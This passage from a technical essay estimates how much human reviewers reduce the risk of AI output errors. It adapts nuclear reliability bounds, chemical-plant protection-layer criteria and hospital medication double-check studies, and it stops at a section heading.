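Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of the square-root method "boggles the mind". Their example is the failure of three adjacent control rods, which are used to shut a reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands, so if failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in a trillion. The study's upper bound was one in a million, which assumes that 1% of single failures involve all three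 rods. The square-root method takes the square root of the product of these two bounds, which gives one in a billion. The ordinary average of the bounds is about 500 times higher.

Lewis and colleagues also compared the study's results with experience. NRC staff had counted one failure of a whole shutdown system in 659 reactor-years. A test had revealed it at a US-designed reactor in Germany. From that count, the reviewers estimated that such a system would fail on about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's figure.

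Samanta and Mitra tried to make the choice less arbitrary by fitting several well-known distributions between the bounds and treating the spread of their midpoints as the model uncertainty. For the AI and the person, the midpoint is 0.45% with a lognormal distribution and 1.05% with a normal one. That spread depends on which distributions the analysts chose, and it may not contain the true value.

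Even if the lognormal curve is right, its midpoint underestimates how many errors will escape, because the midpoint is the median and the expected number of escapes depends on the average. If the bounds are the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles, as Samanta and Mitra assume, the average is 0.68%. Lewis and colleagues report that some readers of the 1975 study mistook its medians for averages and concluded that it predicted fewer failures than it did.

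Where data are scarce, Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single estimate, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. A range from 0.1% to 2% is too wide for many decisions, so a team needs more information to narrow it.

### Using a test set that only partly resembles the AI's errors

The make-up of the reviewer's test can help bound the reviewer's miss rate on errors like the AI's. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 planted errors and misses 10, for a reference miss rate of 5%. The team judges that 100 of the 200 resemble the errors its AI makes, but knows only the overall score. At worst, all 10 misses were among those 100, so the reviewer misses at most 10% of errors like the AI's. If only 10 of the planted errors resembled the AI's, the reviewer could have missed all of them.

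In general, let m be the miss rate on the whole test, f the fraction that resembles the AI's errors, q the miss rate on that fraction and r the miss rate on the rest. Then:

m = f × q + (1 − f) × r

Since r can't be less than zero, q is at most m/f.

| Fraction of the test that resembles the AI's errors | Highest possible miss rate on the AI's errors | Guaranteed risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
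| 100% | 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 25% | 4 |
| 5% | 100% | 1 |

In the last row, the test sets no limit on the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer could miss. A lower miss rate on the test makes up for some of the mismatch between the test and those errors. A reviewer who misses 1% of the whole test has a limit of 20% even when only 5% of the test resembles the AI's errors.

A team that knows which planted errors resemble the AI's should directly count how many of those the human checker missed. The bound is for a team that has only an overall result, such as a published miss rate or a training certificate, and some knowledge of what the test contained.

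"Resembles" has to cover the mix of errors as well as their type. In the earlier probe-set example, people planted 160 arithmetic slips and 40 omissions, while the AI's own errors were 20 slips and 40 omissions. The largest part of the planted set that matches the AI's mix is 60 errors, or 30%. The reviewer missed 14% of all the planted errors, so the upper bound on the miss rate for the AI's errors is 14/30, or 47%. The true rate was 35%. The bound is higher because it assumes the reviewer caught every planted error outside the matching 60, but the reviewer missed some slips there.

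Two corrections raise the bound further. The 5% score comes from 10 misses in 200, so the upper 95% limit on m is about 8%. With f at one half, the bound rises from 10% to about 17%. The AI may also make errors of a kind that the test didn't include. If these are 10% of its errors, the team has to assume that the reviewer misses all of them. Ignoring the sampling uncertainty, the overall bound is then 10% for these errors plus nine-tenths of 10% for the rest, or 19%.

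People have to judge what resembles what, and they can easily overlook subtle differences. A sceptical assessor can choose a low value of f and check whether the conclusion still holds. The bound also assumes that reviewers are as careful in real use as in the test, so a team that tested unusually alert reviewers has to adjust m as well.

### The worst belief consistent with what a team knows

Some teams can say how confident they are in a miss rate but not how their remaining doubt is distributed. Peter Bishop and colleagues published a formal treatment of such claims in 2011, which has grown into a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference. These methods start from a partial belief, rather than the full probability distribution used in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, and use the distribution consistent with that belief that gives the worst answer.

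Suppose a team is 90% confident that its reviewers miss at most 5% of the AI's errors. The worst distribution that fits puts 90% of the probability at exactly 5% and the other 10% on a reviewer who misses everything. If x is the doubt and y the claimed limit, the chance that the next AI error gets past the reviewer is:

(1 − x) × y + x = 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%

The risk reduction factor is 6.9. The calculation has the same form as THERP's formula, with the team's doubt as the degree of dependence. Claiming a lower miss rate helps little unless the team also becomes more confident in the claim. A team that is 90% confident in a miss rate of 0.1% has to use 10.1%, whereas a team that is 99% confident in 5% can use 6%.

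If the reviewers then catch 20 AI errors in a row, the worst case falls from 14.5% to 5.2%, because a reviewer who missed every error would have failed on the first one. However, no number of further successes will bring it below 5%, because the team's belief allows the true rate to be exactly 5%, and the worst case assigns the full 90% to that possibility. To claim less than 5%, the team would need some prior confidence in a lower rate.

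Like the earlier sample-size formulas, this calculation treats every reviewed error as an independent trial. It also assumes the 20 errors came from the same source as future ones. If the team's 10% doubt is about whether the test represents the AI's errors in real use, passing the test doesn't reduce that doubt, and the figure stays at or near 14.5%. With planted errors, this is likely to be the larger doubt.

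Human reviewers can meet this method's requirements fairly well because they don't have to be nearly perfect. The hard part is justifying the 90% confidence. It has to be based on evidence other than the test, such as the reviewers' record with an earlier version of the model, and it has to come from someone whose statements of 90% confidence turn out right about 90% of the time.

### A check that might be perfect

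Some protection systems have two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to multiply two probabilities for such a system without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is built by ordinary engineering and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none.

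The system fails only if both A and B fail. This never happens if B is perfect, and at worst an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails on a demand times the probability that B is imperfect.

This multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault is settled before any case arrives, so A's failure on a particular case does not change the probability that B has one.

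A dose limit in hospital software shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a model recommends a dose above the legal maximum in 0.1% of cases, and a short program rejects any such dose. If engineers judge that the program has a 5% chance of containing a fault, the chance that it lets through an excessive dose in any given case is at most 0.005%. But the 5% has to cover every way the check could fail, including wrong inputs. If the limit depends on the patient's weight and the record lists the wrong weight, the program can let through an excessive dose even if its code is correct.

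Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* that the product is a bound at the aleatory level, meaning that it describes chance once the two numbers are fixed. In practice a team is unsure of both numbers, and its doubts may be linked. Suppose the team thinks there is a 90% chance that the model errs on 1% of cases and a 10% chance that it errs on 11%, an average of 2%. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the check is imperfect. If these doubts are unrelated, the bound is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. If the same misunderstanding of the task would make both the model worse and the check imperfect, the bound is 10% of 11%, or 1.1%.

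A human reviewer can't serve as channel B, because a perfect reviewer would never miss any of the AI's errors, and everyone has lapses of attention. The probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound is the AI's own error rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also limit the product to channels simple enough to be possibly perfect, then model a "quasi-perfect" one. For a reviewer, a natural relaxation is to replace "never misses an error" with "misses at most 5% of the AI's errors". A team that is 90% confident of this gets the same 14.5% as before.

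Littlewood and Rushby's result is more useful for deciding how to divide the work. If a simple program can check for the errors that a fixed rule can detect, it may qualify for a risk-reduction credit that no person can, and the reviewers can concentrate on errors that need judgement.

### Minimum values for joint human error

Nuclear analysts have their own safeguard against multiplying human error probabilities down to an implausibly small number. NUREG-1792, the NRC's guide to good practice in human reliability analysis, suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 without justification. Its reason is that analysts can hardly rule out causes they don't usually model, "such as even a heart attack".

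EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes a minimum failure probability as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. Among the other methods it surveys, one adds a residual probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 to each estimate, and another can't produce a value below 1 in 80,000 because of how its multipliers work. EPRI says these figures reflect their developers' judgement and have no objective evidence behind them.

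Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, a paper from EPRI and two consulting firms, set out three reasons for having a floor:

- Risk software discards combinations whose probability is below a cut-off, so an underestimated combination disappears before a reviewer can question it.
- Methods for estimating dependence vary widely in quality.
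- Illness, distraction and a poor safety culture can affect every action in a sequence, and current methods leave them out. One review of 35 events at nuclear plants found that most involved 6 to 12 small failures that were insignificant on their own.

They object to applying the floor everywhere, because it counts the same cause more than once. In their example, two accident sequences begin with the same event, and each requires three human errors, of which only the last differs. Applying the floor of 1 in 100,000 to both sequences gives a combined frequency equal to the frequency of the initial event multiplied by 2 in 100,000. But if the floor represents a crew member's heart attack, the same heart attack causes the failure in both sequences, and the correct multiplier is 1 in 100,000.

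Their second objection is that the floor can distort priorities. It gives the same value to a sequence with two or three chances for operators to recover as to one with four or five. Plants use rankings based on these values to decide what to practise in training, so they may focus on the wrong scenarios. The floor also doesn't help them decide what to improve, because it doesn't describe a cause. In some models it greatly lengthens the calculation while barely changing the result.

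An example from EPRI's 2010 study shows how a small minimum failure probability can still be too large. After some shutdowns, operators have tens of hours to start cooling a pool of water that absorbs the reactor's heat. They train for this, and they have extra staff to help and time to correct mistakes. Analysts typically give them a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, which can make this one of the larger contributors to the estimated risk of core damage, though EPRI argues it shouldn't be an important one.

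Presley and colleagues recommend calculating the risk without a floor, then again with a floor of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. They acknowledge that neither value has a particular technical basis. If the result stays within the acceptance limits, the analysts record this and stop. Otherwise they look for the accident scenarios responsible and write up whether procedures and staffing would prevent the errors. The double-counting argument holds even though the industry has an interest in lower risk estimates.

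A floor of 1 in 100,000 would be almost useless for human review of AI. If three reviewers each missed 1% of errors independently, they would jointly miss one in a million, and the floor would raise this to one in 100,000. Shared blind spots could easily make the true figure thousands of times higher than one in a million. The floor used in nuclear work is for trained crews following tested procedures, whereas the studies of people checking AI output found miss rates of about 25% to 80%. A floor for AI review would have to come from known weaknesses, such as how often a database that both the AI and the reviewers use is wrong. It could also be counted more than once. If a team lists ten kinds of error and adds a 0.1% floor to each in case the reviewer is ill, it adds 1% in total for an illness that happens 0.1% of the time.

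### Whether worst-case bounds make human review worthless

A fair criticism of the Fréchet bound is that it gives a risk reduction factor of 1 to every reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, however skilled or attentive the reviewer is. The table compares the options for an AI that errs on 2% of cases and reviewers with a reference miss rate of 5%.

| What the team assumes or can defend | Conditional miss probability | Escape probability | Risk reduction factor |
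|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Half of the test resembles the AI's errors | At most 10% | At most 0.2% | At least 10 |
| 90% confidence that reviewers miss at most 5% of the AI's errors | 14.5% | 0.29% | 6.9 |
| Half of the test resembles 90% of the AI's errors, and none resembles the rest | At most 19% | At most 0.38% | At least 5.3 |
| The square-root method | 22% | 0.45% | 4.5 |
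| Nothing about dependence | At most 100% | At most 2% | At least 1 |

The complaint is right about the last row but not about the method in general. A factor of 1 means the team has no evidence about how its reviewers handle this AI's errors, and modest evidence raises it to 5 or 10. The square-root method gives a similar factor without any evidence, so an untested reviewer would get as much credit as a tested one with the same reference miss rate.

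Worst-case bounds cause harm when people use them to choose between options. A hospital that records a factor of 1 for its pharmacists might conclude that it can do without them, when it has only failed to measure what they catch. In a long safety argument, worst cases for every layer can also add up to a nearly impossible situation. A best estimate is better for deciding where to spend money. Lewis and colleagues thought risk models remained useful even where analysts could give only bounds, as long as they stated the results properly.

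The sensitivity test that Presley and colleagues propose lets a team use both its best estimate and the worst case. Suppose an organisation will accept escaped errors on up to 0.5% of cases, and its best estimate is 0.2%. If it can defend the claim that half of its test resembles 90% of the AI's errors, the worst case is 0.38% and the system is acceptable under either figure. If it can defend only a worst case of 2%, the decision depends on the unmeasured dependence, and the next step is to collect more of the AI's own errors and see how many the reviewers catch.

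## When an operator's response counts as an independent protection layer

Chemical plants and fuel depots rely on people to stop accidents, but their safety analysts rarely have the data to measure how often an operator fails for the same reason as the plant. Instead, they give an operator's response to an alarm limited credit for reducing risk if it meets a set of criteria, and no credit otherwise. The same criteria can help decide whether to credit a person who checks AI output.

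### How layer of protection analysis works

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen. Analysts start with an initiating event, something that goes wrong, and multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. In simple studies, they round this chance, called the probability of failure on demand, to a power of ten. They add up the results for all initiating events and compare the total with a target. If the total exceeds the target, they use the gap to work out how reliable an extra safeguard must be.

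In 2005, about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, and the vapour exploded. British depots then had to examine their safeguards closely. The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of regulators and industry, wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which explains how to apply layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to tank overflows.

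Suppose, with invented figures, that staff fill a tank 100 times a year and that filling takes up a tenth of the year. The level gauge sticks once in ten years on average. Staff check it before each transfer, so it causes trouble only if it sticks during a transfer, which happens 0.01 times a year. The operator also forgets to stop one transfer in 1,000, or 0.1 times a year. In either case, two safeguards can still prevent an overflow. A separate high-level alarm prompts the operator to close a valve, and the alarm and response together have a 0.1 probability of failure. An automatic shut-off has a 0.01 probability of failure.

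| | Gauge sticks | Operator forgets to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events a year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Overflows a year if the alarm gets credit for both causes | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 (one in about 9,000 years) |
| Overflows a year if the alarm gets credit only when the gauge sticks | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00101 (one in about 1,000 years) |

The alarm has its own sensor, so it can still alert the operator when the gauge sticks. But when the operator's lapse caused the problem, the same person has to recover from it, and the leadership group warns that this may rule out any credit for the response. The tank meets a target of one overflow in 5,000 years in the first calculation but misses it by a factor of five in the second.

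The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed some of the early LOPA studies that companies did after Buncefield. According to the leadership group, HSE found that companies had counted the benefit of human tasks twice, used over-optimistic human error rates and ignored common-cause failures of equipment.

### What an operator has to do to earn credit

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that meets set criteria and may therefore get numerical credit. The leadership group requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published similar criteria in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) and a 2015 book of guidelines. Bridges, Dowell and Massello, consultants who advise companies on layer of protection analysis, summarise the 2015 version in *Human Response IPLs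 and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (2026). Under that version, the operator's response must be independent of the other layers, specifically designed to prevent the accident, tested periodically, and subject to audit.

A layer is independent if it shares no component, such as a sensor, a valve or a person, with the initiating event or another layer. Bridges and colleagues treat a person who has made a mistake like a faulty part because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue, illness or a wrong instruction, is probably still present when the alarm sounds.

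Analysts disagree about when a colleague counts as independent. The leadership group accepts that one person can catch another's mistake if they are sufficiently independent, for example when one sends fuel to the wrong tank and another controls the filling. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges (2010) excludes everyone in the workgroup of the person who made the mistake, including supervisors, because people who work together soon come to trust one another. He also usually excludes maintenance staff. He makes an exception when enough time or distance separates the two actions, or when an alarm keeps repeating.

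The response must also be complete. Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, sums this up as "detect – think – do" in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016). An alarm that nobody can act on is only part of a layer. Chambers lists three situations in which HSE would refuse credit:

- The operator acts through a valve or other device that belongs to another layer.
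- The operator relies on the sensor and display of the ordinary control system.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

The leadership group also gives no credit for occasional, unscheduled checks. Scheduled checks can count if the operator has time set aside and a written procedure for them, and someone verifies that they happen. Software that reminds an operator when to stop a transfer is not a layer either, because it usually relies on the same operator. The group warns analysts to check whether operators have come to depend on such reminders.

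### How much time the operator needs

The process safety time runs from the start of the problem until it is too late to prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish responding within half of that time. They also want that half to be longer than 5 minutes if the operator can diagnose and fix the problem from the control room, and longer than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant.

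The operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it within this limit. If the only way to notice a problem is an inspection every four hours, detection alone can take four hours. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for the decision after a clear alarm in a simple process and 10 minutes in a complex one. An operator's response to a fault that nobody has seen before gets no credit in LOPA, however much time there is.

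The 10-minute figure comes from Swain and Guttmann's work on nuclear control rooms. They estimated that an operator had about a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40 minutes. The halving has less support. Bridges wrote in 2010 that the choice in the industry guidelines was arbitrary and that he knew of no statistical basis for it.

### Why the usual credit is a factor of ten

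HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm and operator response as a low-integrity function if they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 (a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 or more). This function still needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If a company claims a factor above 10, the alarm and operator together become a safety instrumented system, which must meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries.

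Beyond that limit, HSE refers companies to a guide from an engineering equipment users' association. The alarm should normally be independent of the process control system and stay in view while it is active. The operator should be trained in a simple written response that never varies. The company also has to state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. It considers 0.01 the lowest achievable chance, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring. Its guidance for inspectors on alarm response gives no figure, because estimating an operator's reliability takes a specialist.

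IEC 61511 also limits the credit according to the equipment a layer uses. A plant's ordinary control system doesn't have to meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, so a layer that uses it can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. The same limit applies when an alarm reaches the operator through that system, however good the operator is. Chambers notes that the standard refers to human factors but gives little or no guidance on including them in LOPA.

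The factor of ten also applies to the whole layer, not just the person. If the alarm fails 5% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 1%, the layer fails about 10.7% of the time, so it reduces risk by slightly less than a factor of ten. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether companies do enough to make sure the layer works 90% of the time. He works for Emerson, which sells automation equipment, but this example shows that his question is reasonable.

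In simple LOPA, an operator can earn this credit only once per accident scenario. If the same person answers two alarms, the two layers share a component, so the second gets no credit. This amounts to assuming complete dependence. With a 0.1 chance of missing each alarm, the rule gives a risk reduction factor of 10 for the pair, compared with 18 under THERP's high dependence and 100 under independence. The rule is probably too strict in some cases, but for two alarms close together it understates the risk reduction by much less than claiming 100 would overstate it. The leadership group lets analysts argue for "sufficient" rather than absolute independence if they study in detail how each part of the layer could fail.

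### Testing the operators

A written procedure and a training course don't establish the 0.1 probability of failure. The leadership group wants some form of testing for people that resembles engineers' functional tests of hardware. Bridges and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic data, model predictions, and data from the site.

Expert judgement and the prediction model can give very different answers. Under Bridges and colleagues' expert-judgement route, a response is assigned a failure probability of 0.1 if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the action worked. Their prediction model starts with an error rate of 0.08% and multiplies it for lack of practice and poor conditions. Practising once a year brings the rate to about 2.2%. Slight fatigue doubles it, and a procedure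 that is no more than 75% accurate multiplies it by 20. Bridges and colleagues label both conditions as normal for the process industry, and together they bring the failure rate to 88%. The same operator could therefore pass by expert judgement and get no credit under the model, although with an accurate procedure and the same fatigue the model gives 4.4%.

Three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tested how their operators responded to alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. In 98 tests covering 12 alarms, every operator took the right action in time. Average response times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, and the time allowed ranged from 10 to 30 minutes.

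If all the alarms and operators are alike, the 98 successes give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. But each alarm had only 5 to 12 tests, which give upper limits of 22% to 45% for each alarm alone. Showing that a single alarm's failure rate is below 10% would take 29 tests without a failure. The companies thought that testing 5% to 10% of the combinations of operator and alarm might be enough, because responses to similar alarms are alike. That saves a lot of work, but it could miss one operator who is much worse than the others.

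The tests also didn't measure whether operators would notice the alarm, because the operators received a card. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. Since the observed rate was zero, the doubling only makes sense for the upper limit of 3%, which becomes 6%. That leaves 4 percentage points of the permitted 10% for missed alarms and equipment faults.

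The time limits are also uncertain. The 2026 paper treats them as the maximum time for the response, whereas Bridges listed the same figures in 2010 as process safety times. If the 2010 label is correct, the rule that operators must finish within half the process safety time cuts a 15-minute limit to 7.5 minutes. Operators took 7.0 minutes on average to respond to one of those alarms, so some of them may have been too slow.

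Testing every operator takes little time. Bridges describes a chemical plant with 25 operators and 130 alarm responses. If each test takes 10 minutes, an operator who takes all 130 tests every year spends about 22 hours on them, roughly 1% of their working time.

### Whether to credit operators at all

Some companies give no credit for human responses. Bridges says one reason is that human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure at a particular site. Bridges and colleagues answer that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. They would allow the credit if the site drills the response and records the results. They have a commercial interest in this, since their firm has copyrighted the prediction method, though a site can run the drills without a consultant.

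Chambers is more sceptical but does not reject the credit. He found that companies tended to make optimistic claims about human reliability and rarely analysed the tasks behind them. He also found it hard to show that operators stay as reliable as they were at their first assessment, and he warns that calculating a number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the mistake. The consultants agree that prevention can be worth more. They credit a captive key, which a worker can release only after putting a valve or door in the right position, with a factor of 100.

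Drill results are a better basis for deciding whether to count an operator's response as a protection layer than a rule that never counts it, and a company that ignores them discards a safeguard that probably works. But the drills don't justify relying on an operator as the last defence. British fuel depots had relied on operators both to control filling and to catch problems. After the Buncefield explosion, operators kept those tasks, but the depots added an electromechanical layer as a backup.

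### Applying the criteria to a reviewer of AI output

When a person checks an AI system, the initiating event is the AI's error. The table applies each criterion to arrangements that are easy to mistake for a real check.

| Criterion | Reviewer who gets no credit | What would meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Sees only the answers that the same AI flags as doubtful | Sees every answer, with the original records |
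| Specific and complete | Reads for general quality, and can comment only after release | Looks for named kinds of error, and can stop the release |
| Timely | Has seconds for each answer | Has time for a full check before release |
| Dependable | Has completed a training course | Regularly catches planted errors at the claimed rate |
| Auditable | Clicks "approve" and leaves no record | Leaves a record of what they saw, decided and changed |

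The reviewer in the first row depends on the initiating event, just as an operator whose alarm uses the faulty gauge does, because the AI doesn't flag the answers it is confidently wrong about. The rule about operators who cause the problem also applies to reviewers. An engineer who gives an AI an ambiguous instruction and then reviews the result will probably read the instruction the same way again, so the review deserves no credit for errors caused by the ambiguity.

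The time criterion is simple to check. A reviewer who must approve 1,000 answers in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can do only 80, and the other 920 would get no credit under LOPA. Treating all 1,000 reviews as one slightly weaker layer would hide the fact that 920 answers get no real check.

A log of approvals makes an audit possible but doesn't show that anyone checked carefully, so an auditor also needs test results. The leadership group asks what could make a layer's performance worse and how often to check for it. For human review, an obvious cause is a new version of the model. Bridges and colleagues describe a first audit after about a year and then one every five years, which is far too infrequent for a model that changes every few months.

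Testing is the only criterion that is easier to meet for AI review than in a plant. A serious plant alarm may sound once in several years, while reviewers of an AI that errs on 2% of 10,000 cases have 200 errors to catch. Inserting errors without telling reviewers also tests whether they notice a problem, which the plant drills did not test.

The usual factor of ten is harder to transfer to people who review AI output. It is meant for an operator who hears a clear alarm and follows a rehearsed response, whereas most reviewers get no signal that an answer is wrong and have to find the error themselves. Their task is closer to diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, which Bridges and colleagues exclude from LOPA. A reviewer who checks each dose against a fixed limit might qualify, but one who reads a long report for anything that seems wrong probably would not.

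Meeting every criterion wouldn't make a reviewer's errors independent of the AI's, because the criteria mostly cover shared people, sensors and valves, not cases that are hard for both. IEC 61511 calls for designers to assess dependent failures between layers, but it allows them to use qualitative judgement. Even for the mammography readers who never saw the software's output, crediting a tenfold risk reduction would have been about five times too high on the cancers the software left unmarked.

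## What hospital double-checks of high-alert medicines show

For decades, hospitals have required a colleague to check certain drugs before a nurse gives them, and researchers have counted how many mistakes still reach patients. In these studies, both the person who makes the error and the person who checks are human, but few other safeguards provide as much evidence on how a human check works in daily use.

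Double-check rules usually cover high-alert medicines, which are drugs that can do serious harm when someone makes a mistake with them. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, names insulin, opiates and chemotherapy as examples. Some children's hospitals require a second check for most drugs.

### Independent and primed checks

In an independent double-check, the second nurse determines the drug, dose, rate and patient without knowing the first nurse's result, and the two then compare their findings. A briefing from Macquarie University in Sydney gives the example of two people who each calculate a dose and compare answers, instead of one verifying the other's calculation. In a primed check, the second nurse hears the answer first and confirms it.

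Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and the order is for 15 mg per kg, from a vial with 50 mg in each millilitre. The right dose is 180 mg, or 3.6 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and gets 315 mg, or 6.3 ml. If she asks a colleague to confirm that 315 mg is 6.3 ml, the colleague does the division, finds it correct and signs. A colleague who starts from the chart gets 3.6 ml, which doesn't match the first nurse's answer. If the chart has the wrong weight, neither kind of check would catch the error.

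In the terms of nuclear risk analysis, a primed check has a higher level of dependence than an independent one.

### What researchers found on the wards

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for studies up to October 2018 and found 13 that measured the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

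The largest trial in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Researchers found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. They relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors. Trained observers who watch nurses at work find far more.

In another study in the review, from 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient where two people checked, 16 of 23 where one person checked, and 4 of 12 where staff scanned barcodes. Koyama and colleagues rated this study poor, and ten errors are too few to show that double-checking was worse than single-checking. In a third study, researchers watched nurses in a children's hospital use a 15-step checking procedure. The nurses followed 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although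 having two people work out the dose separately would be especially useful.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes her group's study at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors.

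Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and set out the steps. Nurses did an independent check for 36 doses (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231 (6.5%). A hospital that recorded only whether a double-check was done would have seen a compliance rate above 90%.

The required double-checks made little difference. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

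Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, which were mostly lower-risk drugs. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error in these were 0.71 times the odds in the rest (0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so this is modest evidence that even a primed check can help when a nurse asks for it. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, perhaps because they were unsure about a particular dose. But the nurses who asked were also less likely to be multitasking, and adjusting for such differences may not fully remove their effect.

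### Fewer errors or less serious ones

A safety case is usually about serious harm, so a check that catches only trivial mistakes adds little to it. The reviewer in the Sydney study also rated how much harm each error could have caused. The table gives the unadjusted share of doses in each group.

| Doses with | Check required, not fully done (231) | Check required and done (3,332) | Check optional, not done (1,161) | Check optional and done (416) |
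|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 42.4% | 40.5% | 33.7% | 26.2% |
| Minor errors at most | 29.0% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Potentially moderate or serious errors | 13.4% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% |

The researchers report that optional checks were linked to lower severity, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99). This result counts a dose with no error as the lowest severity, and in the raw figures the whole improvement comes from minor errors. Moderate and serious errors were slightly more common with an optional check, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Where policy required the check, the raw figures show a small drop in the more serious errors, but the adjusted odds ratio for severity was 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15), a range that includes no effect.

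These ratings describe potential harm. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that about 1% to 4% of administration errors injure the patient, so a study would have to be very large to show that double-checking prevents injuries, even if it does.

### Trials with planted errors

Nurses on a ward may double-check the doses that worry them, so checked and unchecked doses are hard to compare. A simulation avoids this because researchers decide who checks and which errors to plant.

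In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which needed a double-check, or the sedative midazolam, which didn't. Both groups faced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs.

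The improvement could be partly due to the drug, because nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. Four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would make the difference look smaller. Koyama and colleagues report that nurses in this trial found both errors more often during independent double-checks than during primed ones, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the type of double-check. Sometimes the second nurse made things worse by reassuring or hurrying a colleague who had rightly become suspicious.

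Westbrook's group published a larger trial in 2026 that tested independent checks directly. In 41 simulations at two children's hospitals, pairs of nurses prepared and gave drugs both with single checks and with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers planted 640 errors across 1,160 doses. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors they faced, and pairs caught 77.7%.

Results differed by experience. Nurses with at least five years of clinical experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with an independent double-check. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double-check, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found that the less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others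 share the task.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. The figure appears to compare each nurse's own performance in the two situations. Together, the two nurses in a pair still caught more errors than one nurse working alone.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counts the errors that double-checks missed. Observers recorded 29 errors that nurses could have caught during the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but didn't notice it. In the other 15, the check seems not to have covered that step. These figures may understate how well double-checks work, because errors that nurses corrected might not have been counted.

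### How often the second nurse misses the same error

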